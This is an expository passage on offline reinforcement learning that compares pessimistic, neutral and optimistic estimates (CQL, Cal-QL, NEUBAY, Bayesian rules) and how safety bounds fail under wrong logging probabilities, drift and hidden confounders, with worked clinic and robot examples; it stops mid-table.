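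Ignoring sampling error, Kumar and colleagues show that the bound still holds if the new policy differs from the one implied by the current Q-values by a total probability of at most D divided by the largest importance weight. In the example, this limit is 1.78/5, so the policy can move about 0.36 of its probability from one action to another. They therefore train the policy at about a tenth of the learning rate they use for the Q-values.

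"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" also proves a guarantee relative to the logging policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy with the highest penalized value is worse than the logging policy by at most a sampling-error term minus the improvement estimated from the log. The sampling-error term contains constants that an analyst rarely knows, so the guarantee can't replace a deployment test on fresh data.

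### The 2020 experiments

Most of the original tests used D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that random actions get 0 and an expert gets 100. When one policy had produced the whole log, CQL roughly matched the best earlier methods. The gains were much larger when the log mixed several policies. On a one-legged robot's log that combined random and expert behavior, CQL scored 110.5, while the best alternative scored 11.1. In two medium-sized mazes, where a four-legged robot has to combine parts of recorded routes, CQL scored 61.2 and 53.7, and no other method exceeded 8. In the two largest mazes, CQL scored about 15 and every other method scored zero.

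Results were more mixed elsewhere. Trained on 1% of a log of Atari games, CQL scored 14,012 in Q\*bert, compared with 384 for the best alternative. With 10% of the log, it fell behind on two of the five games. On one task in which a robotic hand manipulates a pen, plain imitation scored 56.9, while the better of two CQL versions scored 40.3.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the values were too low by comparing the network's average predicted value with the return the policy earned when they ran it. The table gives the predicted value minus the true value for three logs of the one-legged robot.

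| Method | Medium and expert policies | Mixed log | Medium policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −43 | −11 | −7 |
| CQL without the push-up term | −151 | −23 | −157 |
| BEAR | +66 | +1,399 | +4 |

Taking the lowest estimate from an ensemble of 20 Q-functions still gave values thousands too high. The signs of the errors and the ordering of the two CQL versions agree with the theory. But these results are averages over logged states, while the second theorem gives a lower bound at each state. They also come from one simulated robot, so they are better evidence that CQL tends to underestimate than that it does so with any stated probability.

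The push-up term improved the policies as well as the estimates. Removing it cut the return on the medium log from 1,866 to 1,028, but hardly changed the return on the log of medium and expert policies.

### How people choose α

In the two-action example, the policy with the highest penalized value depends on α. With α = 0.1, that policy takes the second action, which looks better in the log, 14.5% of the time, up from 10% in the log, and gains 5% of the possible improvement. With α = 0.01, it takes the second action 55% of the time and gains half of the improvement. With α = 0.005, it takes the second action every time. But if the second action's logged reward of 0.6 was luck and its true reward is 0.3, the policy for α = 0.005 is 0.18 worse than the logging policy, while the policy for α = 0.1 is only 0.009 worse.

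Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, cite three earlier studies that found CQL extremely sensitive to α. Kim and Oh found the same sensitivity in their own tests on a simulated two-legged robot.

In theory, α should be larger when there is less data, and the settings Kumar and colleagues used for Atari follow this pattern, with α = 1 for 10% of the log and α = 4 for 1%. For the robots, they adjusted α automatically during training. The user sets a threshold τ for how much the Q-values that the loss pushes down may exceed the Q-values of the logged actions. If the gap is larger than τ, α rises, and if it is smaller, α falls towards zero. In one medium-sized maze, adjusting α this way increased the success rate to 53%, from 21% with α fixed at 5.

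The user still has to choose τ. Kumar and colleagues tried 2, 5 and 10 and chose among them by checking the predicted Q-values of logged actions, without running any policy. With τ = 2, α sometimes grew into the millions and the Q-values fell to around minus one million. With τ = 10, the Q-values on several logs of human demonstrations rose above one million. No policy could achieve such values, so the user can reject them without a live trial. But this check can't determine which of two settings with believable values gives the better policy. It also doesn't show when to stop training, which Kumar and colleagues call an open problem.

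Where a simulator exists, developers can test the candidates in it. Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay (2026), in *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization*, trained a system that looks up passages of insurance rules until it can decide whether a medical procedure qualifies for coverage. They tried α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and scored their policies in a simulator on 200 new requests. CQL reached the right decision 92% of the time, compared with 62% for the best fixed rule, and imitation learning did just as well as CQL. But CQL got this result by retrieving 20 passages for every request, the maximum allowed.

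A hospital has no simulator it could trust this much, but it can score each setting on held-out records, as the diuretic study did. This avoids live trials, though the hospital still needs a separate test set to evaluate the best-scoring setting.

### Values too low to build on

Many developers want to train a policy on a log first and then improve it with live trials. Very low Q-values cause a problem that appears only once the live trials begin. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) trained four offline methods on a task in which a robot arm picks up and places an object. All four started the live phase at about half the maximum return. CQL's performance then dropped, and it needed many trials to recover its starting level.

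Suppose the policy's usual action truly earns 0.8, but pessimistic training has left its estimated value at 0.2. The system tries another action and earns 0.4. The new action looks twice as good as the old one, so the policy switches to it and performs worse. In the experiment, performance recovered while the Q-values rose to a realistic range, as this explanation predicts. The dip happens in live operation, so a method chosen for its caution can run a worse policy on real users or patients.

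Cal-QL prevents this by giving the pessimism a floor. In the push-down term, it replaces Q(x,a) with

max( Q(x,a), V^β(x) )

where V^β(x) is the value of the logging policy in state x. Once Q(x,a) is below that value, lowering it further doesn't reduce the loss. The analyst can estimate V^β(x) from the rewards the log records between that state and the end of the episode. If the logging policy is worth 0.5 in the example, the usual action's estimate stays near 0.5 or above, and an action that earns 0.4 no longer displaces it. Nakamoto and colleagues call such estimates calibrated. The learned policy's value should still be too low, but no lower than what the logging policy earns.

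The change takes one line of code and adds no setting to tune. Cal-QL did better than the existing methods on nine of 11 tasks. The pessimism remains during the first phase, when values above the floor but below the truth still fall.

### Penalizing fewer actions

CQL lowers the value of any action that the learned policy takes more often than the logging policy did, even if the log contains hundreds of very similar actions. Shimizu, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning*, argue that networks interpolate well between nearby examples and fail mainly when they extrapolate. Their method penalizes only actions far from the data. To find these, they train a second network to reconstruct logged actions. They treat an action as far from the data if its reconstruction error is above the average for the log. Logged actions can exceed that average too, and Shimizu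 and colleagues acknowledge that the network may misclassify them.

Their theorems cover linear problems and assume that estimates near the data are accurate to within ε. With a suitable α, every Q-value is then at most ε above its true value, and for any α in CQL there is an α for their method that gives a lower bound at least as tight. This bound holds at every action, which makes it stronger than CQL's bound on the average, but it depends heavily on the assumption. If the network is badly wrong near the data, nothing in the loss corrects it.

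In experiments by Shimizu and colleagues, their method averaged 80.3 over 15 logs of walking and running robots, compared with 70.4 for CQL. Over six maze logs it averaged 79.2, compared with 50.6. The maze result is weaker evidence for the penalty than it seems, because in the mazes they also added a term that rewards imitation of the logged actions. When they removed the penalty by setting α to zero and left everything else unchanged, the method still scored about 62 in each of the two largest mazes, where CQL had scored about 15. The penalty mattered far more for a running robot with a log of medium and expert policies, where removing it cut the score from 98.8 to 13.4. They also say that the method needs extensive tuning for each environment.

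### Using longer stretches of the log

Kim and Oh's May 2026 method keeps CQL's penalty but changes the target. An ordinary target combines one recorded reward with the network's estimate of later rewards under the learned policy. Kim and Oh instead use Peng's Q(λ), a 1994 technique that averages targets containing one, two, three or more recorded rewards before the estimate. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight the longer targets get. In practice, they use at most five steps of recorded rewards.

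The recorded rewards reflect what the logging policy did, so without the penalty the estimates converge to the values of a mixture that follows the logging policy with probability λ at each step and the learned policy otherwise. The network's estimates for unseen actions then have less influence, so a smaller α can be enough. The penalty also lowers the mixture's average value by only 1 − λ times as much as it lowers the learned policy's. With the Q-values of 0.544 and 0.2 from the two-action example and λ = 0.5, the mixture takes the actions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Its estimated value is 0.441 and its true value is 0.53, a shortfall of 0.089, which is half the learned policy's 0.178.

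Kim and Oh prove that the estimate is a lower bound on the mixture's value if α is large enough. They also prove that, apart from sampling error, the best such mixture is at least as good as the logging policy. Neither result applies to the learned policy on its own.

The table shows total scores on three groups of D4RL logs.

| Tasks | Imitation | CQL | Kim and Oh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots (15 logs) | 744.1 | 1,010.2 | 1,252.1 |
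| Robotic hand (8 logs) | 93.9 | 93.6 | 166.7 |
| Mazes (6 logs) | 120.0 | 303.6 | 397.6 |

The new method was the best of nine, or within 2% of the best, on 22 of the 29 logs. CQL did better on one of the small mazes, scoring 84.0 against 68.6. Both this comparison and the one by Shimizu and colleagues use the six maze scores that Kumar and colleagues reported for CQL in 2020, so neither shows how well CQL could do on the mazes with more recent tuning.

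On the two-legged robot, the new method's scores also varied less with α than CQL's did. When live trials resumed, the new method avoided the initial drop or recovered from it quickly, while CQL's drop worsened as α increased. Cal-QL also avoided the drop but improved much more slowly. Kim and Oh warn that their method may do worse than single-step updates on low-quality logs, where longer stretches of recorded rewards tie the estimates to a poor policy.

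## The case for neutral estimates, and what pessimism costs

A rule that rejects options with little data behind them also rejects good ones. Suppose a clinic knows from years of records that its standard treatment, A, succeeds half the time. A newer treatment, B, appears only ten times in the records. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin for ten trials is 0.39. A pessimistic clinic compares B's lower confidence bound with 0.5, so it switches only if B succeeded at least nine times. (An exact binomial test at the 5% level also requires nine.) A neutral clinic compares the plain averages, so it switches if B succeeded at least six times and chooses at random if B succeeded five times. An optimistic clinic adds the margin to B's average, so it switches if B succeeded at least twice.

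The table shows how much success rate each clinic loses, on average, by sometimes choosing the worse treatment.

| B's true success rate | Pessimistic | Neutral | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.00003 |
| 0.3 | 0.00003 | 0.020 | 0.170 |

If B is better, the pessimistic clinic adopts it only 15% of the time. Suppose each clinic tests 100 such treatments, half with a success rate of 0.7 and half with 0.3. The pessimistic clinic adopts seven or eight of the 50 good ones and almost certainly none of the bad ones. The neutral clinic adopts about 45 good ones and five bad ones. Compared with always keeping A, the average success rate rises by 0.015 at the pessimistic clinic and by 0.080 at the neutral one, where the largest possible rise is 0.10. The difference is easy to overlook because nobody records what a rejected treatment would have achieved.

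### Equal worst cases

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, put all three kinds of rule into one family. Each rule scores option i by

mᵢ + α / √nᵢ

where mᵢ is the option's average reward and nᵢ its number of trials, and picks the highest score. A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it neutral, and a positive α makes it optimistic.

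Choose β so that, with high probability, every average is within β/√nᵢ of the true value. If a rule picks option i when another option, with n* trials, is the best, then i must have had the higher score. Combining that with the limits on the errors gives

loss ≤ (β − α) / √n* + (β + α) / √nᵢ

For any α between −β and β, the right-hand side is at most 2β/√n_min, where n_min is the number of trials of the least-tried option. Xiao and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss smaller than a constant divided by √n_min. So every rule in the family has the best possible worst-case guarantee, apart from constants and the square root of a logarithm. For a single choice with fixed numbers of trials, a neutral method can therefore match pessimistic planning in this worst-case sense.

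Despite the shared guarantee, the largest average loss over all possible success rates for B is about 0.19 for the pessimistic and optimistic clinics and 0.027 for the neutral one.

### Which problems suit which rule

With α = −β, the second term of the bound disappears, and the loss depends only on how much data the best option has. With α = β, the first term disappears, and the loss is small if every clearly worse option has plenty of data, because the rule then can't choose one of them by mistake. The bound for a neutral rule contains half of each term, so it is small only when the best option and the clearly worse ones all have plenty of data, and the other two rules also do well in that case.

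Xiao and colleagues describe a log that covers some options heavily and omits the rest. If the covered options include a good one and no bad ones, the pessimistic rule picks a good option, while the optimistic rule picks an untried bad one. If the log covers all the bad options and none of the good ones, the pessimistic rule picks a bad option, and the optimistic rule picks a good one. In their simulations with 100 options, pessimism did best when the logging policy had concentrated on the best or tenth-best option. Optimism did best when the policy had rarely tried the top options and had tried the others more often.

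The condition that favors optimism is harder to meet, since the log has to cover every bad option. If the log covers five of ten options at random, the pessimistic rule has a smaller bound than the optimistic rule in at least 251 of 252 cases. In simulations with only two options, pessimism and optimism were each best on half the problems, but as the number of options grew, the share on which pessimism beat both other rules approached 100%. These results favor pessimism, but they reflect how often it wins, not how large the losses are. They also assume that coverage is random, whereas people who run a system usually try what they already believe is good.

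No rule is close to the best on every problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that for any method, there is a problem where it loses arbitrarily many times as much as some other method with a good worst-case guarantee. In the clinic's table, the neutral clinic loses almost 700 times as much as the optimistic one when B succeeds 70% of the time, because the optimistic clinic switches to B on almost any evidence. Switching that readily is disastrous when B is bad.

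### Why the posterior mean is best on average

If some problems are more common than others, an analyst can look for the rule that loses least on average. A Bayesian analyst uses a prior to describe how common the problems are and updates it with the data. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces*, by Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024), contains a short proof that picking the option with the highest posterior mean loses least on average.

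Given the data D, the expected reward of option a is its posterior mean, E[r(a) | D]. Picking the option with the highest posterior mean therefore gives at least as high an expected reward as any other choice for every possible D, and so also on average over all datasets. The reward of the truly best option does not depend on the analyst's rule, so the rule with the highest average reward also has the lowest average loss relative to that option. An uncertainty penalty cannot improve the average, and it can make it worse by changing the choice.

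The optimizer's curse also disappears, because given the data, the choice is fixed and the chosen option's true value equals its posterior mean on average. The spurious correlation in the loss formula for planning therefore averages zero. Aouali and colleagues use this to bound the average loss by a multiple of the best option's posterior standard deviation. Jin and colleagues needed a penalty to get a bound of the same form.

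All of this assumes that the prior is right. Suppose B is equally likely to be good (a success rate of 0.7) or bad (0.3). After s successes in ten trials, the odds that B is good are (7/3)^(2s−10). These odds exceed one when s is at least six, so the neutral clinic's rule is best. But if only one new treatment in 20 is good, the best rule requires seven successes. The pessimistic clinic's rule is best only if the proportion of new treatments that are good is between one in 880 and one in 162.

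A clinic that assumes even odds when the true chance is one in 20 loses 0.020 on average, compared with 0.009 for the pessimistic clinic and 0.006 for a clinic with the right prior. Pessimism can therefore be the better choice for someone who doesn't know the prior. A wrong prior can also leave an estimate too high. In the earlier example of 20 options with true rates of 0.5, a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely lowers the winner's estimate only from 0.79 to 0.74.

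Aouali and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it needs a correct prior. In a test built from a million movie ratings, they estimated the prior from part of the data, and their method still did better than methods without a prior. None of those methods was pessimistic, though, so the test shows the benefit of sharing information between movies more than the benefit of neutrality.

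Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, go further and argue against pessimism even for an analyst who worries about bad outcomes. They look for a policy whose loss, compared with the best option, stays below a limit with high posterior probability. They show that penalizing uncertainty can increase this limit even in simple problems, because an uncertain option may turn out to be excellent. With two options and normal posteriors, the difference between their values has the same spread whichever one the analyst picks, so only the means matter and a penalty can't help.

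With more options, it sometimes can. Suppose A is worth exactly 0.5, while B and C have independent normal posteriors with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. If the analyst picks A, the loss stays below 0.20 with 95% probability, but the same limit for B is at least 0.23, because B may be poor while C is good. Petrik and colleagues' algorithm minimizes an upper bound on the loss instead of simply using the posterior mean, and it can hedge by choosing at random between options.

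### A neutral agent on 33 datasets

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) tested neutral estimates on long sequences of decisions. They begin with a choice between two arms, like a pair of slot machines. The log contains only the first arm, which pays out half the time. They train an ensemble, a set of separate models whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. Disagreement is about ten times as high for the second arm as for the first.

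An agent then plays 100 rounds. If it was trained with a penalty that subtracts a large enough multiple of the disagreement from the predicted rewards, it never tries the second arm, however good that arm is. The neutral agent trains on the whole range of models without a penalty and remembers what happens as it plays. It learns to try the second arm briefly and then settle on whichever arm is better. It earns slightly less than the penalized agent when the second arm is worse, and much more when the second arm is better.

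Suppose the trial takes ten rounds. If the second arm succeeds 20% of the time, the agent loses three successes out of an expected 50 by trying it. If the arm succeeds 80% of the time and the agent stays with it, the agent gains 30. But the agent can only get this gain if it can learn during deployment. A neutral agent that had to commit to one arm in advance would also reject the second arm if that arm's posterior mean were below 0.5.

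Ni and colleagues' full method, NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian"), applies the same idea to simulated robots. It trains 100 models of how the robot moves and what reward it receives. It then trains a policy on episodes generated by these models, using one model throughout each episode. The policy has a memory so that it can adapt.

NEUBAY has no penalty to guard against overestimated Q-values, so it relies on long imagined episodes instead. Each episode ends with an estimate of all later rewards, and the longer the episode, the more discounting shrinks any error in that estimate. If rewards lose 1% of their weight per step, 95% of the error remains after five steps but only 13% after 200. To keep errors in the models from building up, NEUBAY ends an episode when the models disagree more than they ever do on the logged data. Episodes often lasted between 64 and 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues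 set a stricter limit, which 10% of the logged data exceeded, Q-values exploded and the score fell to five or less on 16 datasets. NEUBAY therefore still uses uncertainty to decide when to end an episode, even though it doesn't subtract it from the rewards.

Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY had the highest average score of any published method on seven, and on three of those the lead was statistically significant. Its average on 12 logs of walking and running robots was 80.1, compared with 61.6 for conservative Q-learning and 83.6 for the best conservative method. It was much weaker in the mazes, with 28.8 against 64.9 for the best method that also learns a model. Ni and colleagues sorted the datasets by how good the logged behavior was and how much of the problem it covered:

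| Logged data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

The two-armed example suggests that neutrality should help most when the logged behavior is poor. The table only partly supports this, since the group where NEUBAY did best had better data and moderate coverage. The clearest result is that conservative methods usually did better when a fairly good policy had produced a narrow log, which is also where Xiao and colleagues' analysis favors pessimism.

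These methods differ in many ways besides pessimism, so Ni and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by adding a penalty to NEUBAY and changing nothing else. The columns show average scores for different penalty sizes. The last two rows leave out tasks on which the method scored about zero.

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, first collection (12 logs) | 80.1 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
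| Walking and running, second collection (9 logs) | 64.7 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robotic hand (3 logs) | 42.2 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes (4 logs) | 43.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Heavy penalties clearly lowered scores on average, and did so significantly on six of eight low-quality datasets. In the mazes, every penalty worsened the results, so a lack of pessimism does not explain NEUBAY's poor performance there. On a medium-quality log of a one-legged robot, however, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The comparison somewhat favors the neutral version, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for it.

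Each dataset that benefited from a penalty needed a penalty of a different size. Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2022) likewise warn in *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* that results can be highly sensitive to the degree of pessimism. They derive the lower bound from a Bayesian posterior so that nobody has to tune it. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) also combines pessimism with Bayesian inference. It keeps a posterior over models but shifts weight towards those that predict low values.

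NEUBAY also needs tuning. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by running the trained policies in the true environment, which is also how researchers commonly tune the conservative methods in the comparison. The scores therefore show what a method can achieve with good settings.

### Criteria that favor pessimism

To distinguish between the rules, Xiao and colleagues propose judging a method's loss relative to how hard it is to predict the best option's value from the data. A given loss therefore counts more heavily against a method when the log contains many trials of the best option than when it contains few. By this standard, pessimism is nearly optimal. Its loss is at most about the difficulty of that prediction multiplied by the square root of a logarithm, while for neutral and optimistic rules the ratio of loss to difficulty can grow without limit.

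In the earlier example with a twenty-first option, the best option had by far the most trials, so choosing by the lower bound nearly always picked it, while choosing by the plain average nearly always missed it. A criterion that gives most weight to problems like this one will favor pessimism, so the argument for pessimism depends on the reason for that weighting. We have a good reason when competent people produced the log, because they will have tried good options often.

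Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, justify pessimism by the optimizer's curse. They argue that in finite samples, only a pessimistic estimator can reduce the upward bias in the estimated value of the best policy. They therefore look for the least pessimistic estimator that keeps the probability of disappointment below a set limit. The optimizer's curse is a good reason not to report the plain average for the best-scoring option, but it doesn't require an uncertainty penalty. A posterior mean also lowers the estimates of options that look unusually good, by pulling them towards the prior. A fresh sample gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen option's value without changing the choice.

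### Exploring after deployment

The neutral agent in the two-armed problem gained by experimenting while it worked, which may sacrifice reward. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies a learner that starts with a log of past trials and then keeps collecting data. One simulation has 20 options. The log contains 200 trials of each of ten options that succeed half the time, and none of the other ten, which succeed a quarter of the time. By the paper's formula, the optimistic rule needs about 36 trials to rule out each poor option. If the system runs for only 200 rounds, the rule uses essentially all of them on poor options and succeeds half as often as the logging policy would.

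In a second simulation, one of the untried options succeeds 75% of the time. The pessimistic rule never finds it and loses 0.25 per round. Over 200 rounds it loses less than the optimistic rule, which hasn't finished exploring, but over 2,000 rounds it loses far more. Losses from missing a better option grow for as long as the policy runs, while losses from exploration level off.

Sentenac and colleagues combine the two rules by giving the learner a budget for exploration. The learner follows the optimistic rule as long as lower bounds on its rewards imply that its total will stay above a floor, set slightly below what the pessimistic choice should earn, and otherwise makes the pessimistic choice. The formal guarantee is loose, allowing a loss of about 0.44 per round in the 200-round simulation relative to a logging policy that earns 0.5. In practice the method usually performed close to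 the better of the two rules.

They also tested it on records of mobile advertisements, where each option was a model that predicts which advertisement a user will click. When one of the new models was better than the one already running, pessimism led to more clicks over 3,000 rounds, but optimism led to more over 300,000. When all the new models were worse, pessimism led to more clicks over both lengths.

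The worst strategy in every case was to pick the model with the best score on held-out log data and keep it. The running model had selected the advertisements in that log, so the scores were a poor guide to performance on other advertisements. A neutral estimate, with no deliberate bias, can still be badly wrong when the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated.

### Harm that cannot be undone

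Suppose a machine earns 0.5 per round for 100 rounds, and an untried setting might raise that to 0.8. If a bad setting earns nothing for one round before the operator switches back, trying the new setting risks 0.5 for a possible gain of 30, so it is worth trying if the chance of improvement is above about 2%. If a bad setting destroys the machine, the operator risks 50, and the chance of improvement has to be above 62.5%.

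Both answers come from a neutral calculation, which becomes cautious on its own when the harm is permanent, but only if it includes the possibility of destruction. Models trained on a log in which no machine ever broke are unlikely to predict a breakdown, so a neutral agent that relies on them may treat a dangerous setting as a low-risk experiment. An uncertainty penalty still discourages the setting, because it depends on how much the models disagree, even if none of them predicts a breakdown. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for settings where the agent can adapt during deployment, and say that developers can restore the penalties where safety is critical.

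### Caution in the loss function

Where an analyst can state the costs, they can keep a neutral posterior and still act cautiously. Suppose a hospital has to put a number on the harm a drug will cause, perhaps to decide how many doses of an antidote to stock. Each unit by which it underestimates the harm costs 19 times as much as each unit by which it overestimates. Let H be the true harm and a the estimate. Raising a slightly adds a cost of one per unit if H is below a and saves 19 per unit if H is above it. The best estimate is where the two balance:

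P(H ≤ a) = 19 · P(H > a)

The two probabilities add up to one, so P(H ≤ a) = 19/20. The best estimate is the 95th percentile of the posterior. If overestimates and underestimates were equally bad, it would be the median, and if underestimates were three times as bad, it would be the 75th percentile.

Suppose the hospital began by considering all harm rates equally likely, and has since seen ten patients take the drug without harm. The posterior mean is 8%, and the 95th percentile is 24%. The upper confidence bound for ten clean trials was almost the same, 26%, but the 95% now follows from a stated ratio of losses, which a critic can challenge, rather than from a conventional choice of δ. For a normal posterior, the 95th percentile is the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, so the loss function determines the size of the uncertainty penalty. Petrik and colleagues use the same kind of quantile,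 which finance calls value-at-risk.

A percentile is the right estimate when the harm grows with the size of the error, but to choose between two treatments, the analyst can weigh the outcomes directly. Suppose B is initially equally likely to be good or bad, and wrongly switching to it is 19 times as harmful as wrongly keeping A. The clinic should then switch when the odds that B is good exceed 19, which takes seven successes. The pessimistic clinic's requirement of nine makes sense only if a wrong switch is between 161 and 879 times as harmful. An analyst who demands a 95% lower bound because a wrong switch is 19 times as harmful is therefore much more cautious than that ratio implies. Using the 95th percentile in a decision that already weights harm 19 times as heavily would count the same caution twice.

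### What would settle the dispute

The number of successes the clinic should require before switching depends on the harm of a wrong switch relative to that of a missed improvement, multiplied by the prior odds that a new treatment is worse. If a wrong switch does ten times as much harm and one new treatment in 20 is better, the product is 10 × 19 = 190. That falls between 161 and 879, so the pessimistic rule is right. If the harms are equal and half of new treatments are better, the product is one, and the neutral rule is right.

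An organization can estimate the prior odds from its own history. An online shop that has tested hundreds of changes knows roughly what share of them helped. Its history may be misleading if it only ran the changes that passed a strict test, because it never learned how the rejected ones would have done. The shop could fill that gap by running a random sample of rejected changes on a small scale, where the possible harm is minor and reversible. This would also directly measure how much the shop loses by being pessimistic. It could then replay its past decisions under both rules and compare the total losses.

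The answer also depends on how the shop will use the policy. A policy that can adapt has time to make up its losses from exploring if it runs for years, but not if it runs for a week. A hospital may have no comparable history and may be unable to run rejected treatments. It then has to defend by argument both its prior and its judgment of how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Its data may help answer only Xiao and colleagues' question of whether the log contains many trials of a good option.

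## Does the error really fall on the safe side?

A lower bound stays below the true value only with its stated probability, and only if its assumptions hold. If one of them is false, the estimate can converge to a number that is too high. More data then make the bound more likely to exceed the true value, because the safety margin shrinks while the estimate stays too high. Some of these failures can be detected from the log, but others cannot.

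### Wrong logging probabilities

Suppose a log records a probability of 0.005 for an action that the logging policy actually took 1% of the time. For a target policy that always takes the action, the importance weight is then 200 instead of 100, and the estimate doubles. If the action succeeds 80% of the time, the estimate averages 1.6, an impossible success rate that should alert the analyst. If it succeeds 30% of the time, the estimate averages 0.6, which is plausible and higher than a baseline of 0.5. With enough records, the lower bound would exceed the baseline too. If the log had recorded 0.02 instead, the estimate would average half the true value, an error on the safe side.

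Small errors also multiply over an episode. If every recorded probability is 5% too low, the weight of a 20-step episode is 2.8 times too high. Clipping reduces the effect of these errors, since a limit of 10 cuts weights of 100 and 200 to 10.

Averaging the weights in the log can often reveal this mistake, because correct importance weights have mean one. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) uses a version of this condition to rule out impossible weights. With 10,000 records, the doubled weights would average about 2 with a standard error of 0.2, which is clearly wrong. With 100 records, even correct weights average 2 or more in 26% of logs, so the check has little power. It also misses errors that cancel out, such as weights too high for one group of patients and too low for another. Averaging the weights within each group helps detect these errors.

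Hospitals don't record the probability that a doctor would prescribe a drug, so analysts have to estimate it. Kallus and Zhou show that the resulting error disappears as the estimates approach the true probabilities. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues warn in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) that inaccurate estimates may increase the rate of false passes.

### Change after the data were collected

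Thomas and colleagues note that the guarantees of their deployment test are only approximate if the world changes. Suppose a policy's success rate falls steadily from 0.70 to 0.50 over the period of the log. The average is 0.60, and with 10,000 trials, Hoeffding's lower bound is about 0.59, which is above the policy's current rate of 0.50. With 100 trials, the bound would be 0.48, which is still below the current rate. An analyst could detect the decline by comparing the first half of the log, which averages 0.65, with the second half, which averages 0.55, but could not use the log to detect a change that starts after it ends.

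Chandak and colleagues measured how often drift causes false passes. They simulated a recommender system whose users' interests change with the seasons and started it with a nearly optimal policy. They ran an ordinary 5%-level safety test, which assumes that nothing changes, and a new test that forecasts each policy's future performance. The table shows how often each method replaced the initial policy with a worse one at four speeds of drift.

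| Method | No drift | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Test with forecasts | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Forecasts without a test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

Slow drift was the most dangerous for the ordinary test. Fast drift makes the estimates noisier, which widens the confidence intervals, so the test usually keeps the initial policy. Slow drift leaves the intervals narrow enough for the test to approve policies that are about to become worse.

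The new test uses importance weights to estimate the reward a policy would have received in each past episode, fits a smooth curve to those estimates and extends the curve into the future. It measures the uncertainty by repeatedly flipping the signs of the gaps between the estimates and the curve at random and refitting the curve. A candidate passes only if the lower bound on its forecast is above the upper bound on the current policy's. This caution reduces the gain in reward when the environment is stable, to 0.62 compared with 0.85 for the ordinary test. With slow drift, the new test gained more than the ordinary one, 0.28 compared with 0.12.

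The forecasts assume that performance changes smoothly and that the system's own actions don't cause the drift. A sudden break, such as a damaged robot or a new sensor, invalidates the forecasts. The false-pass rate also stayed near 5% in a diabetes simulator where the smooth curve was only an approximation. But both tests were simulations, so the rates may not hold under real drift.

### Hidden causes of both action and outcome

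Observational studies once suggested that hormone therapy reduced coronary heart disease in women after menopause by 40–50%. The Women's Health Initiative then ran a randomized trial alongside an observational study. Kallus and Zhou describe how it had to stop the hormone arm of the trial early because heart disease had increased. One likely explanation for the different results is that women who chose the therapy also exercised more and ate better, and the data did not fully record these habits.

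Such an error can be large. Suppose half of patients are fit and half are frail, and the log doesn't record which. Doctors give a drug to 90% of fit patients and 10% of frail ones. The drug has no effect. Fit patients recover 80% of the time and frail ones 40%, so the true recovery rate is 0.60 under any policy. But most treated patients are fit, so 76% of them recover, compared with 44% of untreated patients. Doctors treat half of all patients in the log, so the analyst gives every treated patient a weight of 2. The analyst estimates a recovery rate of 0.76 for treating everyone and 0.44 for treating no one, and with a large log the confidence intervals around both estimates are very narrow.

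The weights average exactly one in this example, so the earlier check detects no problem. Splitting the data or collecting more of it from the same doctors doesn't help either. If doctors had instead preferred to treat frail patients, the estimate for treating everyone would have been too low. An analyst who knows how doctors choose whom to treat may be able to guess the direction of the error, but can't determine it from the log alone.

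### Sensitivity bounds

Kallus and Zhou's method allows for hidden causes up to a stated strength. Write μ for the probability of the logged action given what the log records, and μ* for its probability given the hidden cause as well. They assume a limit Γ, at least one, on how far the odds can differ:

1/Γ ≤ [ μ*/(1 − μ*) ] / [ μ/(1 − μ) ] ≤ Γ

With Γ = 1 there is no hidden cause. Let W = 1/μ. Then W − 1 is the odds against the action, so the true value of 1/μ* lies between

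1 + (W − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(W − 1)

The worst case for a policy is a weighted average of outcomes in which patients with bad outcomes get the highest allowed weights and patients with good outcomes get the lowest. According to *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), finding these weights takes only a one-dimensional search, even when outcomes have many possible values.

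In the example, W is 2 for everyone. With Γ = 1.5, the weights can range from 1.67 to 2.5, and the lowest possible recovery rate for treating everyone is (0.76 × 1.67) / (0.76 × 1.67 + 0.24 × 2.5) = 0.68. The table shows this lower bound and the upper bound for treating no one at several values of Γ. The true rate is 0.60 for both policies.

| Γ | Treat everyone, lower bound | Treat no one, upper bound |
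|---|---|---|
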